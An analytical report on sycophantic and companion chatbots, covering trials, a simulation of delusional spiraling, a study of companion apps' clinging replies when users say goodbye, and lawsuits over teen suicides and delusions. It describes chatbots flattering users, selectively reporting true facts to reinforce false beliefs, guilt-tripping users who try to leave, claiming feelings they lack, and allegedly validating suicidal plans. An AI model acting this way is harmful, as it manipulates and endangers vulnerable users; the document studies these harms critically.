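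The researchers adjusted even the randomized comparisons for time spent with ChatGPT, which complicates the results. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.16 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.35. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. If keen users tend to be lonelier, this makes voice look better than it is. The adjustment also leaves out any harm that the engaging voice did by getting people to talk for longer.

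Heavy chatbot use could be a cause or a result of having less company. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found some evidence for both. People who had less social contact at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more saw their social contact decline over the month (−0.217). The second correlation is stronger, but usage accounts for less than 5% of the differences between people in how their social contact changed. An illness or a divorce during the month could also have both increased use and reduced contact.

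Participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the improvement could equally have come from the holidays or the season. Some of the people most important to study may also have dropped out, since fewer than two in five of the 2,539 who joined finished. Those who stayed used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day on average, barely more than the researchers required. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, far less than someone who talks to a companion chatbot for several hours every night.

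### Why averages can hide the people at risk

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use, using programs to search more than three million conversations for emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They focused on people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Among about 6,000 of these users who spoke mainly English, most showed any given sign rarely or never, but a small number showed some signs in more than half of their conversations. Over the three-month study, the signs mostly stayed level or became less common, but they increased among a minority.

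The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT caused those increases because they knew little about the users' lives. A bereavement, for example, could make someone's conversations more emotional whatever the chatbot did. A survey with 4,076 responses was also limited because people chose whether to answer it. Still, the users who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey also had conversations with more affection and requests for support, so the programs were probably detecting something real.

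If emotional use is this concentrated, average results from a trial can miss serious harm. The MIT and OpenAI study had nine groups of about 109 people. If one person in a hundred were vulnerable to severe dependence, each group would contain about one such person, and even a drastic change in that person would hardly move the group's average. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether sycophancy had a larger effect on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, and found no significant difference. Such tests work for traits that many participants share, but they cannot rule out a rare vulnerability, particularly one that the questionnaires did not cover.

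### A chatbot that acts like a friend

In the trial that comes closest to testing companionship, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's personality. They found a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, confided in users, simulated emotions and claimed experiences a program cannot have had.

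In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to about 4 points. People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. A developer who relies on ratings from a first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later.

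People with the warm versions were more attached to the chatbot. Averaged over the month, they were 6.04 points sadder when conversations ended and relied on it 2.71 points more. Sadness at parting increased every week with all versions, and faster with the warm ones, while the feeling that the chatbot understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in research on addiction, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

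That comparison is suggestive, but the effects fall far short of addiction. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and it is normal to feel some regret when a month-long routine ends. The figures also compare warm versions with deliberately cold ones. The researchers estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was mildly warm, so the difference between an ordinary chatbot and a warmer one would probably be smaller.

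Enjoyment and attachment were both highest with moderately warm versions and lower with the warmest. A company that chose the personality its users liked most could therefore end up close to the one that attached them most, without measuring attachment. Discussing emotional topics rather than politics raised reliance by 8.61 points, about three times the effect of a warm personality, so limiting a chatbot's warmth would leave much of the reliance in place.

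Four weeks of chatbot use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another longitudinal study, by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off. In their paper on the lessons of social media, Li and colleagues mention research in which people who used a companion chatbot for a week felt less lonely right after using it. These results are compatible, because someone can feel better after every conversation and be just as lonely a month later. The temporary relief may still be worth having for a person who has nobody else to talk to that evening.

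### How agreement can build a false belief

The trials measured attitudes towards people and chatbots, but some users have also reportedly developed delusions. Someone who reasons about evidence in the ordinary way can become certain of something absurd by talking to a program that only agrees, if they are wrong about what kind of source it is.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has discovered a new law of physics. He asks a chatbot, and it agrees. He assumes that it is twice as likely to agree if he is right as if he is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, then tells him to double his odds each time:

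- before asking: 1 to 9, or 10%
- after one agreement: 2 to 9, or 18%
- after three agreements: 8 to 9, or 47%
- after five agreements: 32 to 9, or 78%

If the chatbot agrees with everybody, it was just as likely to agree with the user whether he was right or wrong. Its five agreements were therefore no evidence, and he should still be only 10% confident that he is right. His arithmetic was correct, but he wrongly assumed that the chatbot was more likely to agree if he was right.

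*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a simulation. A user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion, and is more likely to voice the one she currently finds more probable. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of news, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making something up if necessary.

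The simulated user updates her belief perfectly but assumes that every report from the chatbot is impartial. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened to half of the users when all replies were. The chatbot has no goal of convincing her. When she first voices doubts, it gives her a report that supports them, which strengthens her doubts and leads her to voice them more often.

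Stopping the chatbot from inventing things reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a chatbot can also mislead by choosing which true reports to share. In the simulation, a random piece of news supports the false claim 40% of the time, but at least one of two pieces supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A chatbot that picks whichever of two true reports the user would rather hear can therefore usually support the false claim, and the user will treat that report as if it were chosen at random.

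### Why knowing about sycophancy is not enough

Warning users about sycophancy should work well against a chatbot that flatters constantly. Suppose a warning leads the man who thinks he has discovered a law of physics to consider it equally likely that his chatbot is honest or that it agrees with everyone. He believes an honest chatbot would agree 80% of the time if he were right and 40% if he were wrong. After five agreements, he should be 96% sure that the chatbot agrees with everyone and only about 13% sure of his discovery.

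Sycophancy is harder to detect when a chatbot flatters people only some of the time. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who fully understood how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it was being sycophantic. The user had to infer this from the conversation while also deciding what was true. A series of reports supporting the user's belief could mean that the chatbot was flattering the user, or that it was honest and the user was right. Ignoring a mostly honest chatbot would be a mistake, because it does provide real information. But in some conversations the reports happen to come in an order that makes a partly sycophantic chatbot look reliable, and the user gives its flattery too much weight.

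Delusions were much rarer among these informed users than among naive ones, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the rate fell because the flattery became obvious. Informed users had more trouble with a chatbot that could report only true facts than with one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. The researchers compare this with a result from economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the number of convictions by choosing what to investigate, even though the judge knows what the prosecutor is doing.

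The remaining risk is small in this model because the informed user starts undecided and understands the chatbot correctly, so her confidence has to be justified on average. Across the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, far less than one half.

The simulation shows that a chatbot's agreement could produce delusions in a careful reasoner, but it involved no human participants. The simulated user cannot consult other people or look anything up elsewhere. The researchers present this user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, which is doubtful because a stubborn person who ignores chatbots reasons less well but is safe from this effect.

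The three-week trial was a partial test and found no general spiral. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow over time. But they chose from a set of everyday topics, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they had little chance to build up one grand idea.

### Manipulation or bad advice

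Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, so an effect can be harmful without being manipulative. The fall in social satisfaction in the three-week trial may be an example. If the researchers' explanation is right, people compared their friends and family with the chatbot for themselves and became less satisfied as a result. The sycophantic chatbot's advice may also have contributed, since it was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice from the other versions. The correlation between heavy use and loneliness is even weaker evidence of manipulation, because it doesn't establish that the chatbot influenced anyone.

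The advice about quarrels is harder to classify as manipulation or merely bad advice, because a chatbot that takes the user's side and gives bad reasons has still given reasons the user can examine and reject. But people ask for an outside opinion because they expect it to depend on the facts, and in these experiments the researchers had decided whether the chatbot would side with participants before they typed anything. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Cheng and colleagues also found that a reply influenced people more when they thought its source was objective. If agreement persuades people because it falsely appears independent, it works by deception, which is enough for manipulation under Rudinow's definition. The sycophantic reply about the candle shop is less clearly deceptive, because the woman had asked the chatbot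 to tell her she was right.

By the same reasoning, the selective chatbot in the simulation manipulates the naive user. Every report it gives her is true, but she believes she is seeing a fair sample. The manipulation is also individualized, because the chatbot chooses each report to suit the opinion she has just revealed. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent would not call this manipulation, because the chatbot has no plan for what she should believe. The informed user is not deceived about the method, so her mistakes are mostly bad luck with an unreliable source.

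The warm chatbots are the most plausible example of manipulation through emotion. They claimed feelings and experiences that they did not have, and people became more attached to them. But participants knew they were talking to an AI and may not have taken these claims literally. The trial also changed several traits at once, so it cannot show whether the attachment came from the false claims or from the humour and interest. The case for manipulation is stronger when a chatbot makes an emotional appeal just as a person is trying to leave, as some companion apps do.

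## Companion apps: Replika and Character.AI

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell a relationship with a chatbot, while general assistants such as ChatGPT mainly sell help with tasks. The two categories overlap, since people also grew attached to GPT-4o, but companion apps have several features that encourage attachment.

Companion apps give each chatbot a persona, with a name, a face and a manner of speaking. Replika offers each user a single companion, while Character.AI hosts millions of characters created by users, including fictional heroes, celebrities and romantic partners. The apps also store details from earlier conversations and bring them up later. Freire and colleagues warn that such personalization can make a statistical process look like care. Many apps send notifications worded as if the companion were wondering where the user has been. Some charge for intimacy,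 as Replika did when it reserved romance for paying subscribers.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which depend on people coming back. The incentive to prolong a single conversation varies with the source of revenue. An app with advertisements earns more from a longer chat, but a subscriber who chats for longer pays the same fee and uses more computing power.

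### How many people use AI for company

The largest recent survey of young people, a Gallup study from November 2026, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Most were lukewarm about the relationship. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of Poles.

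People who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or using AI had made them lonelier. Most of them must have had at least one strong in-person friendship, as about 93% of the whole sample did. Even if everyone without one had used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the companion users.

Other surveys of young people give similar figures. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Gallagher's *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction* (2025) reports research by the charity Common Sense Media, which found that one in three teenagers in the United States used AI companions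 for social interaction and relationships.

Figures for American adults vary much more. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social ties of some kind to AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which only 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap. These surveys also don't measure the reach of dedicated companion apps, because a teenager who treats ChatGPT as a friend could count as a companion user.

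They don't measure dependence either. Nguyen and colleagues found some sign of overreliance in most of the donated Replika and Character.AI conversations they analysed, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, scattered through otherwise ordinary talk.

### Replika's users after February 2023

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed the app's erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues write that users reported reactions resembling grief. Many felt that the companion they knew was gone, although its name and face were the same. The next month Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

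The grief is good evidence that users were attached to their companions but poor evidence that the company manipulated them, because selling intimacy and then withdrawing it is closer to breaking a promise. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which some users of a companion app called Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after it shut down. Withdrawing a companion therefore does some harm of its own, probably most to the people who depend on it most.

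In the same month, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for breaches of privacy law, including using people's data without a valid legal basis. The authority did not have to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone, and the case provides no evidence about how Luka trained its model.

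Some users have credited Replika with saving their lives. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,006 students who used the app. The students were lonelier than is typical, and 30 of them (3%) reported that Replika had stopped their suicidal thinking.

Such reports deserve some weight, because someone who stopped thinking about suicide one night knows something about that night that no researcher could observe. But she can't know what would have happened without the app. She might have rung a friend, or the thoughts might have passed, as they often do. The survey also recruited current users, so it would have missed people who had left because the app made them feel worse, and anyone who had died. It can show that some people sincerely believe the app helped them, but not what share of all users it helped or whether the benefits outweigh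 the harms.

The same caution applies to reports of harm. Someone who blames an app for a breakdown also doesn't know what would have happened without it, and the people who post about it online are not a random sample. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial found no general benefit, but it was too small to detect rare rescues or rare catastrophes. If both happen, shutting an app down could harm some people as much as it protects others.

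### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, treated it as a romantic partner and withdrawn from his life offline. She also alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him to end his life.

Google was a defendant because two of its former employees had founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders. Google says it had no part in developing the products, according to Jeff Horwitz of Reuters (2026).

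The companies argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, writing that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She left the question open for later in the case, so she did not rule that chatbot output has no constitutional protection, as people sometimes say. She also accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech.

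The order's product liability ruling may matter more for training. Conway allowed claims about defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Under that approach, a court could examine how a company built and trained a chatbot without deciding which sentences the chatbot was allowed to produce.

Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. The ruling on speech remains a preliminary one by a single trial judge. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled several other suits over self-harm and suicide that year.

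If Garcia's account is accurate, the case is close to the individualized manipulation people fear, in which a chatbot responds to everything a lonely boy tells it over a long private relationship. But her complaint gave only one side's account of what he read and why he acted, and it could not show what another teenager in the same state would have done without the app.

### Kentucky's complaint

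In late 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, alleging that it had designed its products to put "engagement over child wellbeing". Much of the complaint was blacked out until 7 October, when the state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed an unredacted version.

Horwitz describes several conversations that Kentucky says took place in 2025. One chatbot allegedly insulted a user who felt low about their appearance and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight. Another allegedly encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. A user wrote to the company's help centre that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged them to kill themselves. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children, but the circumstances of the chats are unclear.

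The theory of approval training fits some of these allegations better than others. A chatbot that goes along with a user's wish to hurt himself resembles the model in Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy conversations, where training on ratings led it to encourage harmful habits. Insults to a child are harder to explain this way, since few people rate abuse highly. Perhaps the model was playing a hostile character the user had chosen.

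Role-play makes such transcripts hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues worked with 155 transcripts from an earlier study and left out 41 that consisted only of storytelling, in which a user's words may not reflect how the user feels. A lawyer or journalist who sees an excerpt may not know whether it is storytelling. But a child can be in real distress during a story, and an app that keeps a cruel character in role at that point has a serious design fault, whatever caused it.

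Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and could not. But this was one reporter's test, done after the company had added crisis tools and placed restrictions on minors, so it is weak evidence about what children experienced in 2025.

### The limits on minors after the bankruptcy

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, five days after Coleman's filing. In court papers quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million and emphasises the cost of development. The lawsuits probably contributed to the bankruptcy but may not have been the main cause.

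The Character.AI app may well survive the company's bankruptcy. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a new company, Smirks and Pangs, as the winning bidder for the platform and its AI models, with an offer worth more than $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The sales still needed a judge's approval, and *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives the hearing dates as 7 and 8 December.

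A coalition of 40 attorneys general had already warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Character.AI's chief executive says the new owner is committed to the same standards. This is only partly reassuring, because the statement would not stop the owner from changing its mind.

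The states also object to the sale of private conversations. Dupré reports that, according to the states, the company holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale in November. They are concerned about privacy, but records of what kept millions of people talking would also help anyone who wanted to train a more engaging companion.

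### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues sampled ordinary conversations, whereas lawsuits involve the worst ones. They looked at the moment just after a user says she is leaving, when her wishes are clear.

They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. The most engaged users therefore also say goodbye most often.

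The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell from a prepared list. Two of the researchers read each reply and looked for six tactics, such as guilt, neediness and refusing to let the user go. They found at least one in:

- 59% of replies on PolyBuzz
- 57% on Talkie
- 31% on Replika
- 26.5% on Character.AI
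- 13.5% on Chai
- none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real, not the users. The conversations were also very short, so the apps gave these replies before any relationship had formed. The study therefore can't show how they reply to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

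To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot called Jessie, which they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one modelled on the apps' tactics. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
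|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| The chatbot needs the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| The user owes it an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |

The researchers did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies fitted two categories.

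The paper reports that the tactics increased engagement "by up to 14×". The multiple is that large mainly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost nothing afterward. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic kept people for about 82 extra seconds. That is a small harm on one evening, though it might add up over hundreds of evenings.

Statistical tests linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied again. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. Some reassured the chatbot that it had been good company. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the chatbot's hint at something unsaid worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

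This is among the clearest evidence that chatbots can manipulate people in the sense used here. The replies exploited good manners or curiosity to keep people chatting just after they had said they wanted to leave, and some made false claims about what the chatbot needed. But the manipulation was hardly individualized, since everyone in a group received the same sentence, and it worked without using anything the person had revealed except the wish to leave.

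People's dislike of being manipulated only partly protects them. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell. It rose to 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it pleaded to be needed, but it was only 43 when the chatbot had one more thing to say. So people did not resent the tactic that held them longest, and a company that watched for complaints would probably miss it.

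### Where the tactics came from

De Freitas and colleagues do not settle why the apps produce these replies. Whether their study is evidence about training incentives depends on the reason.

A company could have trained its model on time spent in the app, so that clingy replies scored well, or instructed the chatbot to keep people talking. On apps with user-made characters, the character's creator might have written the instruction, for example by describing a jealous boyfriend who objects when someone leaves. The model could also be imitating human writing, in which lovers often beg each other to stay.

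The mix of tactics is some evidence against the idea that the apps were trained for engagement. Such training should have favoured hinting at something unsaid, which kept people more than twice as long as complaining that they were leaving early. But the apps used the complaint about twice as often as the hint, and their two most common tactics were the two least effective. The evidence is limited because the experiment tested only one sentence per tactic, on people new to the chatbot, and guilt may work better on someone who has grown fond of it.

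Chai's maker has published how it increased engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a reward model that chose among draft replies according to how likely they were to keep people talking. It lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Yet of the five apps that used manipulative farewells, Chai used them least often. This is some evidence against the idea that rewarding engagement is what makes chatbots try to stop users from leaving, though Chai may have changed its methods before the farewell study, and five apps are too few to establish a pattern.

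The arm-grabbing reply suggests that the apps were imitating online role-play, because they wrote it as a stage direction between asterisks, a convention people use there. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, both offer large casts of characters, as one would expect if the personas were responsible. But Character.AI also offers a large cast, and its rate was lower than that of Replika, which has a single companion.

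Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that design intent matters, and they are probably right. But Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose and business model, and presumably in its instructions and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

A company could test this better by running its model without the persona and instructions. If the clinging disappeared, they were responsible, and editing them might fix it. If it remained, the company could send the same goodbyes to versions of the model saved before and after training on users' behaviour. An increase after training would suggest that the training was the cause, while similar rates would suggest the model had learned something earlier that produced the clinging. The companies should already have the instructions and perhaps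 the saved versions, but outsiders would need their cooperation or a court order to get them.

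## ChatGPT users in delusion and suicidal crisis

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some people suing the company allege that the chatbot became a companion and then did serious harm. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), call the case the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI.

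### What Adam Raine's parents allege

According to Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for schoolwork such as geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and empty, and in December he mentioned suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that ChatGPT treated these thoughts as understandable and kept the conversation going, and that it later gave him information about suicide methods and validated his plans.

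By March 2025, according to the complaint, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT. That is about eight times as long as the heaviest user spent in the month-long MIT and OpenAI trial.

The allegations closest to individualized manipulation concern his family. Adam once wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam let him see, but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. Later Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and asked him to let their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. The first of these replies, like the manipulative reply about the candle shop, uses what a user has said about a relative to make the relative seem a lesser friend.

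The lawyers also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The second number is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a raw count would include any message in which ChatGPT named a suicide hotline. A more significant allegation is that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

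### The design decisions the parents blame

The parents blame GPT-4o's memory, which OpenAI switched on by default, its humanlike expressions of empathy, its flattery, and its repeated offers to keep talking. They also fault OpenAI for not making ChatGPT cut off conversations about suicide, even though it refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics. They argue that OpenAI's Model Spec required the model to refuse self-harm requests but also to assume good intentions and not ask users what they meant. They allege that Altman moved the launch up to the day before a Google event, which compressed months of safety testing into a week. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before Adam's death.

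Only some of this comes from training. Memory is a product feature, and OpenAI could add a rule for ending dangerous conversations without retraining the model. The flattery is more likely to come from training, but the complaint's evidence for this is indirect. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", which referred to the update that OpenAI withdrew. That update came out 13 days after Adam died, so it cannot have affected him. The sycophantic version from late March could have, but most of the conversations in the complaint came before it.

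The parents' best technical evidence comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in a test of single questions, but 73.5% in a newer test of conversations with several turns. In their complaint, the parents attribute the gap to the longer conversations, but part of it may be due to OpenAI also making the newer test harder by drawing on difficult examples from real use. Even so, a company that tested mainly with single questions would have greatly overestimated how well the model treated someone like Adam.

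The Raines asked the court for damages and an order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. They did not ask it to stop OpenAI from training new models.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's claim that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that he had also told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

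OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that he disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI's reminder that its policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

The appeal to the policies is weak. The California rule that the Raines rely on requires a product to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A company whose policies ban suicidal use has evidently foreseen it. The claim about disguised intentions is stronger, because a model can't respond properly to a crisis that a user hides. But if the moderation software flagged hundreds of messages, Adam was hiding his crisis poorly or only some of the time.

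Both sides agree that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources, but the complaint calls these mentions perfunctory and alleges that ChatGPT then answered the dangerous question anyway. How much the 100 referrals matter depends on what followed each one. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal and each side quotes the passages that help it.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they don't decide the case. The Raines argue that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor" in his death, and in California a substantial factor does not have to be the only cause. A bad reply may be most likely to change the outcome for a teenager who was already at risk.

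### The coordinated proceeding in California

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a new judge could take charge of them. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and the common legal disputes. Unlike a class action, it leaves each family with a separate claim, decided on its own facts.

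The proceeding has grown quickly. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits in July, with plaintiffs' lawyers expecting 50 or more and litigation that could last for years. By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026).

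A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which they must prove that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, they must prove negligence or something like it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. Judge Conway's ruling in the Character.AI case, which let claims about an app's design go ahead, may help the families, but it doesn't bind a California court.

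At least one related case is proceeding separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate's suit alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His estate sued in federal court over his suicide, and in April 2026 a judge refused to put that case on hold (Daily Journal, 2026). So two courts could reach different conclusions about his conversations with ChatGPT.

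### Suits over delusions

The Tech Justice Law Project and another firm filed seven of the coordinated suits in November 2025. Four concern deaths. In the other three, people who survived delusions allege harms including involuntary commitment, debt and damage to their professional reputations.

A July 2026 lawsuit shows how hard such claims are to judge. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that, because it lacked safeguards, ChatGPT drove him deeper into the delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Bipolar disorder can produce delusions without any chatbot, and a person in a manic episode may stay up all night talking to one. The illness could therefore explain both the delusions and the heavy use. But he alleges that ChatGPT made an existing illness worse,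 not that it created one. This more modest claim is easier to believe, although the effect is harder to measure.

Three more suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, alleges that months of manipulation by ChatGPT brought on psychosis in Mariah Hill, who longed to communicate with a dead loved one, and in Garrett Works, who wanted an authoritative source of information. Both are recovering.

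The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into bleak philosophical conversations, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. They say he had no history of mental illness. He first voiced suicidal thoughts in late March, more than a month after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so if the family's account is right, the problem did not end with that model.

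The number of suits is a poor measure of how often such harm happens. The complaints also aren't independent of each other, because they describe different families' experiences but largely share a theory of what went wrong. The petition to coordinate the first eight cases describes ChatGPT's memory, empathy, sycophancy and constant availability in almost the same words as the Raine complaint, which some of the same lawyers wrote.

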